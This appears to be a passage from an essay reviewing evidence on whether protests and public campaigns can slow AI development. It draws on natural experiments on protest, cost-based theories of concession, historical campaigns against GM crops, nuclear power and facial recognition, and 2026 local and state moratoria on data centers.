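A politician who learns that most voters want AI regulated may still do nothing if few of them would change their vote over it. Protest can raise the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people when they vote or act, even when it doesn't change which side anyone favors.

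The political scientist Omar Wasow studied the effects of protest during the American civil rights movement. In the Science News interview *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, he said that as protest grew, more Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem. When protests turned violent, public concern shifted to crime and riots, so protesters can also draw attention to an issue they did not choose.

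*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) found that the Democratic presidential vote share was 1.6 to 2.5 percent higher in counties near nonviolent protests, according to a summary by the teaching site PoliSciData. It also found that violent protests probably moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, which may have been enough to decide the election. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in *Stanford Social Innovation Review* against applying these findings too directly today, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest and racial politics have changed.

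The estimate for nonviolent protest has another weakness. Wasow compared counties near protests with similar counties elsewhere, but activists may have protested in places that were already moving toward the Democrats. Researchers would like something to place protests at random, and rain comes fairly close to doing that.

In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on April 15, 2009, the day income taxes were due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. The researchers compared places that had the same historical chance of rain in April but different weather that day, counting 0.1 inch or more as rainy. Fewer people rallied where it rained. If the rain affected later politics only by keeping people at home, any political difference between wet and dry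 places must come from the difference in turnout. Dividing the political difference by the turnout difference gives an effect per protester.

An extra 0.1 percent of the local population at a rally raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.9 percentage points. The Harvard Crimson (2013) reported a total of 3.2 to 5.8 million extra Republican votes, about seven for every protester. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democratic members were more likely to retire where the weather had been dry.

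Two checks make it less likely that the result is a coincidence. In the same analysis, rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies, never produced as large an effect. Rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict how the same places had voted in 2008, before the Tea Party existed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because neighboring counties share weather, so they are not independent tests.

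Lohmann's theory cannot fully explain these results. A politician should learn nothing about voters' opinions from a crowd that was small because it rained. If politicians were using the rallies to judge public opinion, the effect should have faded as polls and elections gave them better information, but Madestam and colleagues found no decline in the effect on how members of Congress voted. The researchers think the rallies worked by bringing people together. Many organizers of local Tea Party groups first met at a rally, then spent the next year and a half recruiting, raising money and getting neighbors to vote.

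If that is right, AI campaigners should care a great deal about what marchers do after the march. A march of 500 people that produces ten local groups might achieve more than a march of 5,000 that produces none. But the Tea Party had an advantage, because its supporters already had a major party to vote for.

### Do other protests show the same effect?

*Do Protests Work?* (Dickens, 2025) reviews five natural experiments on protest, which are studies that use something like the weather to imitate random assignment. Dickens had donated to PauseAI US the year before and openly preferred to find that protests work, but still criticized some of the favorable evidence fairly strongly.

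A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that dry weather during the protests was associated with a shift toward the Democrats. But rain in the fortnight beginning April 29, about a month before the protests started, predicted the election result almost as well. Six of nine such checks gave a statistically significant result where there should have been no effect. Weather in one month may be related to weather in the next, or something else about rainy counties may explain the votes. Dickens left the study out of the combined estimate.

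A study of the 2017 Women's March found that larger marches raised the vote share of women candidates in both parties the following year. Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the study used a mixture of weather measures chosen by a statistical procedure.

Places where it rained on the first Earth Day, April 22, 1970, had less support for environmental spending in surveys from 1977 to 1993, and more birth defects about ten years after the event. Rain on other days predicted neither. The proposed explanation is that Earth Day events built local support for environmental protection, which reduced pollution. But of five pollutants examined, only carbon monoxide showed a clear change, and Dickens suspects that this was a false positive. Without better evidence of cleaner air or water, it is hard to be confident in the birth defect result.

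Combining the Tea Party and Women's March results, Dickens estimated that each additional 1 percent of the population at a protest raised the favored side's vote share by about 12 percentage points. At that rate, the largest AI march in London in 2026 would have moved the British vote by less than 0.02 percentage points, even assuming that the American figure holds in Britain and that some party stood to gain.

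### When does a target give in?

Companies don't depend on votes as politicians do, but protests can cost them money. Young (2024), a historian, argues that even the civil rights movement won mainly by hurting white business owners. In Young's account, the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and the boycott of Birmingham businesses in 1963 cost owners so much that they came to support integration. The usual account gives more credit to public sympathy after police attacked peaceful demonstrators.

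The political scientist Joseph Luders turned the cost argument into a general theory in *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes* (2010). He argues that a movement's target gives in when it expects its disruption cost to exceed its concession cost. Disruption cost is what the target loses if the campaign against it continues, such as sales, staff or votes. Concession cost is what it loses by granting the demand. Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* sets out the four types of target that result from this comparison.

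| Type of target | Disruption cost | Concession cost | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformer | Low | Low | Goes along with local custom |
| Accommodator | High | Low | Grants the demand |
| Resister | Low | High | Refuses firmly |
| Vacillator | High | High | Alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A target's type can vary with the demand. For example, an AI company might face protests, canceled subscriptions and rejected job offers that it expects to cost $60 million over the next year. The protesters ask it to publish its safety test results, which would cost $15 million in staff time, legal work and embarrassment. The company agrees because publishing would save it $45 million.

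Now suppose the protesters ask the same company to stop training more capable models, which it expects would lose it $20 billion in future profits. The protests are just as large and still cost it $60 million. They would have to cost more than 300 times as much before stopping became cheaper, so the company refuses. If $60 million is enough to worry its managers, they might behave like vacillators, perhaps by setting up an advisory board or saying they would favor a halt under the right conditions.

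Making both demands at once can make the company less likely to grant the easier one. The company is willing to spend $15 million to publish its tests because it expects less disruption in return. If publishing would satisfy only a fifth of the protesters, and the rest plan to continue until training stops, the company would avoid just $12 million in disruption and may refuse both demands. A campaign with an ambitious goal can avoid this by promising to call off a particular boycott in exchange for a particular concession, but it has to be able to keep the promise.

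The protesters could also try to lower the concession cost. Much of the $20 billion might be business the company expects to lose to rivals that keep training. A law that stopped every company from training would remove that part of the loss, which is one reason to take the demand to governments instead. A government also has to weigh what it could lose, including investment and the votes of people who like the technology.

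A similar split happened in Northern Ireland in 1968. Civil rights marchers' demands included fair access to public housing and an equal vote in local elections. Police beat marchers in Derry on October 5 in front of television cameras, and pressure on the Northern Irish government grew, including from London. In November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced reforms to housing allocation but did not grant the equal vote. The package divided the movement. Moderates called a truce, while a more radical student group planned another march.

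Turner and De Fazio think Luders leaves out ideology and emotion. William Craig, O'Neill's minister of home affairs, resisted the marchers' demands so stubbornly that he lost his job, and went on opposing the movement for years. AI company leaders may also have convictions that do not fit this kind of calculation. An executive who believes that superintelligence will cure most diseases might accept heavy losses to keep building it, while one who privately fears it might welcome an excuse to slow down.

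The cost theory has better evidence behind it than a few famous boycotts. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) compared Southern cities after Black college students began sitting in at segregated lunch counters in 1960. Sit-ins greatly increased the chance that a city's lunch counters would desegregate, and so did protests in nearby cities. Desegregation was also more common where opponents were weak and the movement's supporters had economic leverage. I think the theory's supporters would say that desegregating cost the owners fairly little, since they could keep the same business and serve more customers.

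Pressure on businesses can also influence governments. In *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, Andrews and Gaby (2015) studied how President Kennedy came to propose major civil rights legislation in 1963. Most protesters at the time targeted local restaurants, theaters and hotels, but their main influence was on national politicians. This fits both Young's account and the one based on public sympathy, because the same boycott could cost a shop owner money and create a crisis for the president.

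Researchers can directly measure some of the damage protests do to companies with traded shares. In a 2007 paper, the sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined protests against American corporations from 1962 to 1990. They calculated abnormal returns, meaning the change in a share price beyond what the wider market would predict. For example, if a share that normally moves in step with the market rises 0.4 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, its abnormal return is minus 0.6 percent. King and Soule found that protests did more damage when they concerned workers or consumers and when newspapers covered them heavily. Protests did less damage to companies that had already had a lot of coverage, probably because investors had other information to go on.

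Frontier developers get so much media coverage that investors may learn little from another march outside their offices. A strike or a customer boycott would be more likely to worry investors. Even if the share price fell, that would only be a disruption cost, and King and Soule's results do not show that the companies they studied changed anything.

In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 experts ranked the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. Fishman and Everson disagree with the common assumption that disruption is the main route to major concessions, and argue that movements can also win by talking with those in power.

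### How good is the evidence on policy?

Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review*, by James Özden and Sam Glover, found moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion, public debate and voting. It estimated that protest could shift votes by 2 to 5 percent and opinion by up to 10 percent. It reported low confidence that protest changes policy, on which the studies disagreed, or politicians' beliefs, on which there were few studies. Among the five stages of influence, the evidence is much stronger for protest's effect on attention than for its effect on rules.

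When Social Change Lab published the review's findings online, one reader objected that its confidence ratings were based on how many sound studies supported a claim. By that standard, 1,000 studies of a useless tactic would produce about 50 positive results by chance and earn the top rating. Özden replied that he and Glover had also looked for studies with negative results, and that all five of their best studies on voting had found an effect in at least some places. The chance of five false positives in a row is about three in ten million, but that calculation assumes that nobody ran other studies, found nothing and left them unpublished. It also counts as positive a study of 30 European countries that found an effect in Western Europe but none overall.

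The same reader argued that a survey Social Change Lab ran before and after disruptive climate protests in Britain could have missed a backlash. People sometimes give pollsters the answer they think is respectable, and a protest can change what seems respectable. Özden answered that only 18 percent of respondents supported the protests, so any pressure to give a respectable answer probably worked in the opposite direction. That reply is reasonable, but people can dislike a protest and still feel they ought to support climate action. Social Change Lab itself gave the survey little weight.

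Dickens tested how much unpublished failures might matter by adding, for each real study, an imaginary one that found no effect. The combined effect on vote share fell from 1.6 percentage points to 0.8 and was barely statistically significant. For Earth Day, both estimates used environmental attitudes in place of votes. Dickens still put the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90 percent. However, the natural experiments all concerned large, nationwide American protests whose demands were already within the range of normal politics. Mandatory safety testing probably falls within that range too, but it is less clear that a permanent ban on general-purpose AI does.

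The closest evidence on policy itself comes from studies of the Tea Party's effect on votes in Congress and of the civil rights movement. Those movements were far larger than any AI campaign so far, and Biggs and Andrews note that several other recent studies failed to find any positive effect of protest. To fill part of the gap in evidence, Wouters (2025), in *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences*, proposed a five-year project on how protest and public opinion affect each other, a relationship Wouters calls "critically overlooked".

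## Has the public ever stopped or slowed a technology?

Public campaigns have helped stop or slow several technologies, though mostly in particular countries and sometimes for only a few years. None of these cases has a control group, but some can be compared with places where the same technology met a different response.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by altering a plant's DNA, for example so that soybeans survive a weedkiller. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups and some farmers wanted to keep these crops out of European fields and shops, or at least to make companies label them.

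In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification (GM) was. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a paste made from GM tomatoes. In March the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. Later that year the first American GM soybeans reached European ports, where activists tried to block some of the ships. In February 1997 the public learned of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM crops rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 51 to 81 percent in Greece.

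Governments and shops acted against GM crops at about the same time. In 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, said it would drop GM ingredients, and the other big supermarkets had followed by the spring of 1999. The EU stopped approving new GM crops after 1998. In June 1999 five governments, which together had enough votes to block approvals, said they would allow no more until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing. No law banned new GM crops, but this de facto moratorium lasted until May 2004, when the European Commission allowed imports of a GM sweet corn. Campaigners got a halt that began within about three years of the first shipments and lasted more than five years.

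The mad cow scare might have been enough without the campaigns. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but British officials had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, and many Europeans stopped trusting such assurances. Sales of the GM tomato paste are some evidence against this explanation. The paste was clearly labeled and cheap, and shoppers kept buying it for more than two years after the beef announcement. Supermarkets dropped it in 1999, after the campaigns had grown and a scientist had claimed on television that GM potatoes harmed rats. He made that claim in August 1998, five months after Iceland's decision, so it can't explain the whole change either.

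Trade interests, the other rival explanation, probably made the moratorium less expensive for Europe than it would have been for the United States, but they were probably not the reason for it. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 that Europe was shutting out their exports. But Europe had little soy farming to protect, and several of the largest seed companies were European and wanted approvals.

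Campaigners seem to have had the most effect by directing a general loss of trust at a particular product. Supermarkets were then easy to pressure because they feared losing customers and could switch to ordinary soy at little cost. The first national bans came earlier, so the supermarkets reinforced the political shift rather than starting it. Campaigners also had allies in power after Green parties joined the governments of France in 1997 and Germany in 1998. They did not need huge crowds. No GM protest of the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, but activists got plenty of press when they dressed as superheroes and took over Monsanto's offices.

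Activists also destroyed crops in test fields, often secretly at night, to make trials more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some of that drop must be due to the moratorium, since companies have little reason to test crops they can't sell.

The effects outlasted the moratorium. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe still imports a great deal of GM soy for livestock feed, so the campaign affected European crops more than animal feed. Most scientists who study the question think approved GM foods are as safe as ordinary ones. If they are right, the campaign succeeded against the wrong target, and people who fear a mass movement on AI worry that it would do the same.

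### Nuclear power in Germany and France

In the 1970s, West Germany and France both had large antinuclear movements that wanted to stop the building of reactors and eventually close the existing ones. In February 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, and the utility never built it. In July 1977 about 60,000 people marched on a reactor site at Creys-Malville in France. A police grenade killed one of them, and the state finished the reactor anyway. France went on to get about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

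German protesters had more ways to delay a project than French protesters did. State governments issued the licenses, and local courts could halt construction. Proportional representation let the Greens, who had formed on an antinuclear platform, enter parliament in 1983. In France, a centralized government and a state-owned utility made the decisions, and the voting system kept small parties weak. France also had little coal to burn instead, and its civilian program shared scientists and institutions with its nuclear weapons program. Because the countries differed in so many ways, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of protest, but it does show that crowds of similar size can have very different results.

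The Fukushima accident in Japan on March 11, 2011, is a better test because France and Germany were responding to the same disaster. France kept its reactors. In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated a slow phase-out in 2002, but Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, which was worth around €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies. The day after the accident, about 60,000 people formed a human chain to a reactor near Stuttgart, in a protest they had planned before the accident. Merkel suspended the extension two days later. The Greens won the state election there later that month, and parliament voted for a faster phase-out in June.

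The 2010 extension would probably have stood without the accident. The movement was also necessary, because it had led to the earlier phase-out law that the government returned to and to the Green party that was threatening to take Merkel's voters. On this reading, more than three decades of protest laid the groundwork for a decision that the government then made within days. The decision held even when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices in 2022, though the government had to pay compensation to the power companies.

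### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign had a simple demand: the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, wrote its founding appeal in 1980. Within about three years, petitions had gathered several million signatures, voters in nine states had backed a freeze in referendums, and the House of Representatives had passed a nonbinding resolution in favor. On June 12, 1982, perhaps a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. That was about 0.4 percent of Americans, a far larger share than any AI protest has drawn.

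No freeze followed, and both countries kept building and testing weapons through the 1980s. People dispute whether the campaign pushed President Ronald Reagan toward later treaties, especially the 1987 treaty that eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles.

Reagan's public statements are poor evidence that he changed his mind. In April 1982 he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you", but that autumn he suggested that foreign agents had helped to instigate the freeze movement. A private remark to his secretary of state in 1983 is stronger evidence, because he had no audience to please. He said that if arms control remained a hot issue, he might go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. He thus gave political pressure as a reason for making the proposal.

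However, Reagan had already proposed scrapping intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, before the American campaign reached its peak. Huge protests in Western Europe that autumn may have influenced the offer. The Soviet Union accepted only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the freeze movement had already faded. Supporters of Reagan's military buildup argue that the missiles he deployed in Europe in 1983, over the protesters' objections, gave him something to trade. The campaign probably made Reagan more eager to negotiate, but it is hard to see how it could have brought Gorbachev to power. The missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

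### City bans on facial recognition

Facial recognition is the only AI technology among the cases here. Civil liberties groups wanted to stop police and other city agencies from using software that matches faces in photographs or video to a database. San Francisco passed the first outright city ban in May 2019, by a vote of eight to one. Fortune (2019) reported minimal local opposition. Campaigners mostly lobbied through coalitions, and the city acted within months without their needing mass marches.

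San Francisco gave up little by banning facial recognition. Its police were not using the technology at the time, according to MIT Technology Review. The law covered 53 city departments but made exceptions for the airport and the port, and it still let the police use footage from private cameras, according to *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, from the trade news site Biometric Update. Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020 by also banning private businesses from using facial recognition (Kohne and Kocsis, 2020, *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*).

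Mass protest played a part in Amazon's decision to stop selling facial recognition software to police in 2020. After a police officer killed George Floyd that May, millions of Americans demonstrated against police violence. In June, Amazon suspended these sales for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. Other companies, including Clearview AI, kept selling facial recognition software to police departments.

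Many of the bans on facial recognition were weaker than they looked. The Markup (2021) examined 17 of them and found that in six cities, including Boston and Pittsburgh, officials acknowledged loopholes that let police get facial recognition information, for example through another agency. New Orleans passed a ban by six votes to one in 2020 but reversed it by four to two in 2022, according to CPO Magazine. Virginia ended its ban on local police use a year after approving it. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed such reversals to rising crime and lobbying by developers.

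It is uncertain how many city bans on facial recognition still stand in 2026, and nobody seems to publish a current count. Counts of how many were passed also vary. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, while the digital rights group EFF counted at least 17, including San Francisco's, by 2022. Few outright repeals have been reported, so most of the bans probably survive on paper. The New York campaign Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* still cites Boston, San Francisco, Portland and Minneapolis as models.

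Police may break the rules that survive. New Orleans kept some limits when it reversed its ban, but Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, reported that police continued a live face recognition program that violated them, despite a claim that it had been paused. San Francisco supervisors were due in July to consider a bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology in general, according to Bultman (2026), in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*.

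Campaigners have also had new wins in 2026. Milwaukee's police department stopped using facial recognition in February, though prosecutors are still pursuing cases in which police had used it (Blake, 2026, *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*). Erie County, New York, banned private businesses from collecting biometric data after the grocery chain Wegmans used facial recognition on shoppers (Next City, 2026, *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back*). Even more localities have been dropping cameras that read license plates. EFF's *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (2026) cites an estimate that three localities a day were halting contracts with Flock, a leading supplier, in September.

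### Which cases resemble AI?

Four features help explain why some of these campaigns went further than others: whether people could see the harm, whether users had a substitute, whether a few companies stood to make most of the profit, and whether the technology had military value. Concentrated profits give campaigners an obvious target, but also give those companies a strong reason to lobby.

| Technology | Visible harm | Substitutes | Concentrated profits | Military value |
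|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in Europe | None confirmed, but unrelated food scares | Ordinary crops | High, among seed companies | Very low |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Coal, gas, later wind and solar | High, among a few utilities | Low |
| Nuclear power in France | The same accidents | Few at home in the 1970s | High, but state-owned | Substantial, through shared institutions |
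| Nuclear weapons | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and test fallout | Conventional forces, in part | Moderate, among contractors | Very high |
| Police facial recognition | Wrongful arrests | Ordinary detective work | Fairly low | Low for city police |
| Frontier AI | Some harm now, with the worst fears about the future | Existing models and human labor, in part | Very high | High |

Campaigners did best where users had a good substitute and the technology had little military value. Visible harm seems to matter less than people often suppose, since campaigns against GM crops had some success without it. Frontier AI appears to lack a good substitute and to have substantial military value, and its profits are larger than in any of the other cases. Six cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and the features that matter for winning a modest regulation might differ from those that matter for winning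 a pause.

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has joined several AI protests, reads the history more hopefully. He studied the GM case for 70 to 80 hours and argues that it shows how a small movement can beat a rich industry in only a few years, without a catastrophe. He estimates that protest raised the chance of the European moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. His estimates are 10 to 30 points for Germany's nuclear phase-out and 5 to 15 for the arms treaties after the freeze, but he spent only a few hours on each.

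Such estimates are easy to inflate. If the moratorium had a 30 percent chance without protests and a 60 percent chance with them, the protests added 30 percentage points. Someone who assumes that the moratorium was certain once protests began, because it did happen, would credit them with 70. Harrison made this mistake in his first definition and changed it after a reader pointed it out.

His critics object to the comparison. One argues that politicians see AI much as their predecessors saw railways, as a source of enormous profit and national strength, and would need a clear scientific consensus on the danger before they saw it more like CFCs, the chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators. The United States banned most CFC sprays in the late 1970s after scientists warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 researchers reported a hole in it over Antarctica, and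 two years later governments agreed by treaty to cut CFC production. DuPont, a leading manufacturer, expected to profit from replacements. By one estimate, the treaty's limits would have brought the United States $3.5 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs even if no other country had joined. Few governments think a pause in AI would benefit them if they paused alone.

Landowners and canal companies helped defeat the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825. But Parliament passed a second bill the next year, and the line opened in 1830.

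The same critic worries that politicians who only respond to frightened voters will restrict useful, narrow AI and leave dangerous AI unrestricted. The critic thinks campaigners should urge politicians to consult scientists rather than increase public pressure. Harrison replies that CFC campaigners did both, and that expert advisers had an easier time when the public was already alarmed.

Harrison cites two cases in which public opposition helped limit nuclear weapons programs despite their military value. Sweden worked toward nuclear weapons for years and formally gave up the effort in 1968, partly because public opinion had turned against it. In Kazakhstan, protesters forced the cancellation of 11 of 18 planned nuclear tests in 1989. But Swedish leaders had also come to doubt that a small arsenal would protect them, and Kazakhstan later gave up its inherited weapons with American money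 and technical help. An American president who believed that superintelligence would decide the contest with China would face a harder choice than either country did.

Part of Harrison's 2023 case is now out of date. He thought biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were lobbying at the time, and cited more than $140 million in American spending from 1998 to 2003. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a single pro-AI political network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Harrison also thought the main obstacle to a pause was that it had almost no political allies. Political support has since improved somewhat, at least in Britain, where dozens of parliamentarians have called for safeguards.

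Another difference favors the critics. European governments could stop GM crops by refusing to let anyone plant or sell them in Europe, but a country that bans the training of powerful models at home would still be exposed to the effects of models trained elsewhere. Safety campaigners also want governments to refuse a system before anyone has built it. The closest precedent is probably Harvard's plan to test equipment over Sweden for spraying sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, objected in 2021, and the university's advisers recommended a halt within weeks, but Harvard, unlike a company, had no shareholders expecting a return.

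### Abolition as a model

Joseph Miller of PauseAI prefers a different precedent, the British campaign against the slave trade. He told Transformer that abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, even though the trade was "deeply embedded in the economy". Slavery was not a technology, but the comparison bears on whether a moral campaign can defeat a profitable industry. Abolitionists founded their committee in 1787, and by 1792 about 390,000 people, roughly 4 percent of Britain's population, had signed petitions. The House of Commons voted that year for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords blocked it. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, 20 years after the committee's founding, and took three more decades to end slavery itself in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation. Even if public opinion moved quickly, the law took decades to change, which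 is longer than people who expect superintelligence within a few years think they have.

### The technologies nobody stopped

This section covers only cases where campaigners won something, or nearly did, which makes protest look more powerful than it is. If campaigners had opposed 100 technologies and stopped five, someone who studied only those five would find plenty of clever tactics but might never learn that the other 95 campaigns had used the same ones.

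Many campaigns against technologies have failed. English textile workers known as Luddites began smashing machines in 1811. Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death, the government sent in the army, and factory owners kept installing the machines. American activists opposed GM crops with many of the same arguments as European activists, but lost. Most state legislatures that considered banning or severely limiting facial recognition rejected the proposals, according to an industry analysis in SDM, a security trade magazine. One New Hampshire committee did so unanimously. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, concludes from older inventions such as the printing press and electricity that useful technologies nearly always spread in the end. Harrison answers that this can take a long time. The Ottoman Empire held out against the printing press until 1727, and AI safety campaigners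 would welcome a far shorter delay.

There is also an opposite bias: once a technology has failed, people tend to assume it was never going to work and forget the campaign against it. More than 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups lobbied against Boeing's planned supersonic airliner before the Senate cut its funding in 1971. Most accounts now stress the plane's rising costs and engineering problems. These were real, and it is difficult to say whether Congress would have kept funding the plane if nobody had objected.

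## Have data center campaigns slowed the building of AI?

Residents who oppose data centers have helped stop or delay dozens of projects, and hundreds of American towns and counties have paused construction. The effect on AI itself is probably much smaller, because companies can often build elsewhere and AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

### Why residents can block a data center

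Unlike releasing an AI model, building a data center requires land with the right zoning, permits for equipment such as backup generators, a connection to the electricity grid, and water if the cooling system uses it. Different public bodies and utilities usually control these, so a company needs several approvals, and opponents may be able to stop the project by blocking just one of them.

The officials who control zoning are also easy to reach. According to TechRadar's *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers*, local councilors are far more likely than state lawmakers to know their constituents personally, and a packed town hall meeting threatens a councilor's career more than a member of Congress's. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) points out that the industry can't easily match that contact because it would have to lobby hundreds of local governments at once. Being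 easy to reach also puts officials at risk. In Indianapolis, somebody shot at the home of a councilman who had backed a data center.

A council often gives up fairly little by refusing a data center, so the refusal has a low concession cost, in Luders's terms. The council loses some tax revenue, and the area loses construction work, which is why construction unions often favor building. But a data center may bring few lasting jobs. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* cites a Brookings Institution report that found fewer local jobs than many proponents claim, with some types of data center providing mostly temporary work. According to The Next Web's *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’* (2026), a Georgia Tech study found that metropolitan counties get most of the economic benefit, while rural communities host the buildings and pay higher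 electricity bills.

### From proposal to decision in Tucson

In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, voted three to two to sell and rezone 290 acres outside Tucson for a data center complex called Project Blue. County officials had signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Residents did not learn that Amazon's cloud business was expected to use the site until local reporters found its name in county records.

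The county had approved the project, but the developer also needed Tucson to annex the site so it could use the city's reclaimed water for cooling. Annexation required a city council vote. Opponents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition, and hundreds of people came to public meetings that summer. They objected to the project's secrecy and to the amount of water and electricity it would use in a desert city. On August 6 the council unanimously rejected the plan.

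The developer changed the design, and by September it was proposing air-cooled buildings on the same land, under the county's rules and without the city's water. In December the state's utility regulators approved a contract to supply the electricity.

Residents had won a unanimous vote and a design that would use much less water, but they had not stopped the project. Counting the August vote as a blocked data center would overstate what the campaign achieved.

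### Nearly 500 local pauses and bans

By October 7, 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium on data centers or banned them, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). TechRadar found just 35 cities with proposed restrictions or bans, 28 of them active, around the time New York was considering its own moratorium. Local pauses spread quickly in the second half of the year, but the gap is so large that TechRadar probably also used a narrower definition.

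The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so about 1.3 percent of them had acted. That figure is not very informative by itself, because most of the others have no site a developer would want. A pause also has no effect where nobody was planning to build. Aton reports that most of the moratoria are temporary, meant to give officials time to write standards. Some of these communities will presumably approve data centers later, under stricter rules.

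Even so, the rules make building slower and more expensive. A developer with a dozen possible sites has to follow a dozen sets of negotiations, any of which could produce a new noise limit or a demand to pay for power lines.

### Statewide moratoria

State lawmakers were slower to act. They did file more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute lists proposals ranging from a one-year halt in New Hampshire to a ban on large data centers in Oklahoma until November 2029.

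Campaigners in Maine nearly won the first statewide moratorium on new data centers. The legislature passed a moratorium on those above 20 megawatts, to last until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. She did so because it would have blocked a data center planned for a town that had struggled since its mill closed and needed the jobs, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026).

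New York's legislature passed its own bill on June 4, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on July 14 that made New York the first state with a statewide pause. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains how the order differs from the bill.

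| | Governor's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data center covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length | Until the state finishes an environmental review, which Hochul expects to take about a year | One year |
| Other provisions | Guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers | Public hearings before future permits, and separate electricity and water rates |
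| Status on December 2, 2026 | In force | On its way to the governor |

The order halts only certain state environmental permits, so it is narrower than the phrase "statewide moratorium" suggests. Projects that need only local approvals can go ahead, as can those whose state applications were complete by July 14. Data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medicine, education or some kinds of research are exempt. A developer could also avoid the order by planning a 49-megawatt site, although the legislature's bill might later cover it.

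It is hard to say how much building the order has prevented. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid by May 2026, more than ten times the total for all large projects in 2022. But such requests cost far less than construction, and developers often make several for every site they build. ABC News noted that New York had not been a destination for the biggest data centers.

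Campaigners probably deserve a good deal of credit for the order, since Hochul issued it while the legislature's bill was still unsigned and before an election in which electricity prices were an issue. But they got less than legislators had voted for. An official in her administration called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act. A less generous reading is that she gave voters a moratorium while sparing developers of medium-sized data centers. Supporters of the bill rallied on December 2 to urge her to sign it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough*).

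Oregon followed in September, when Governor Tina Kotek told state agencies to stop work on requests to use state land for data centers until July 1, 2027, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*. In October she asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, a step that DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* called a de facto moratorium. That month a state senator in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, proposed a three-year halt there.

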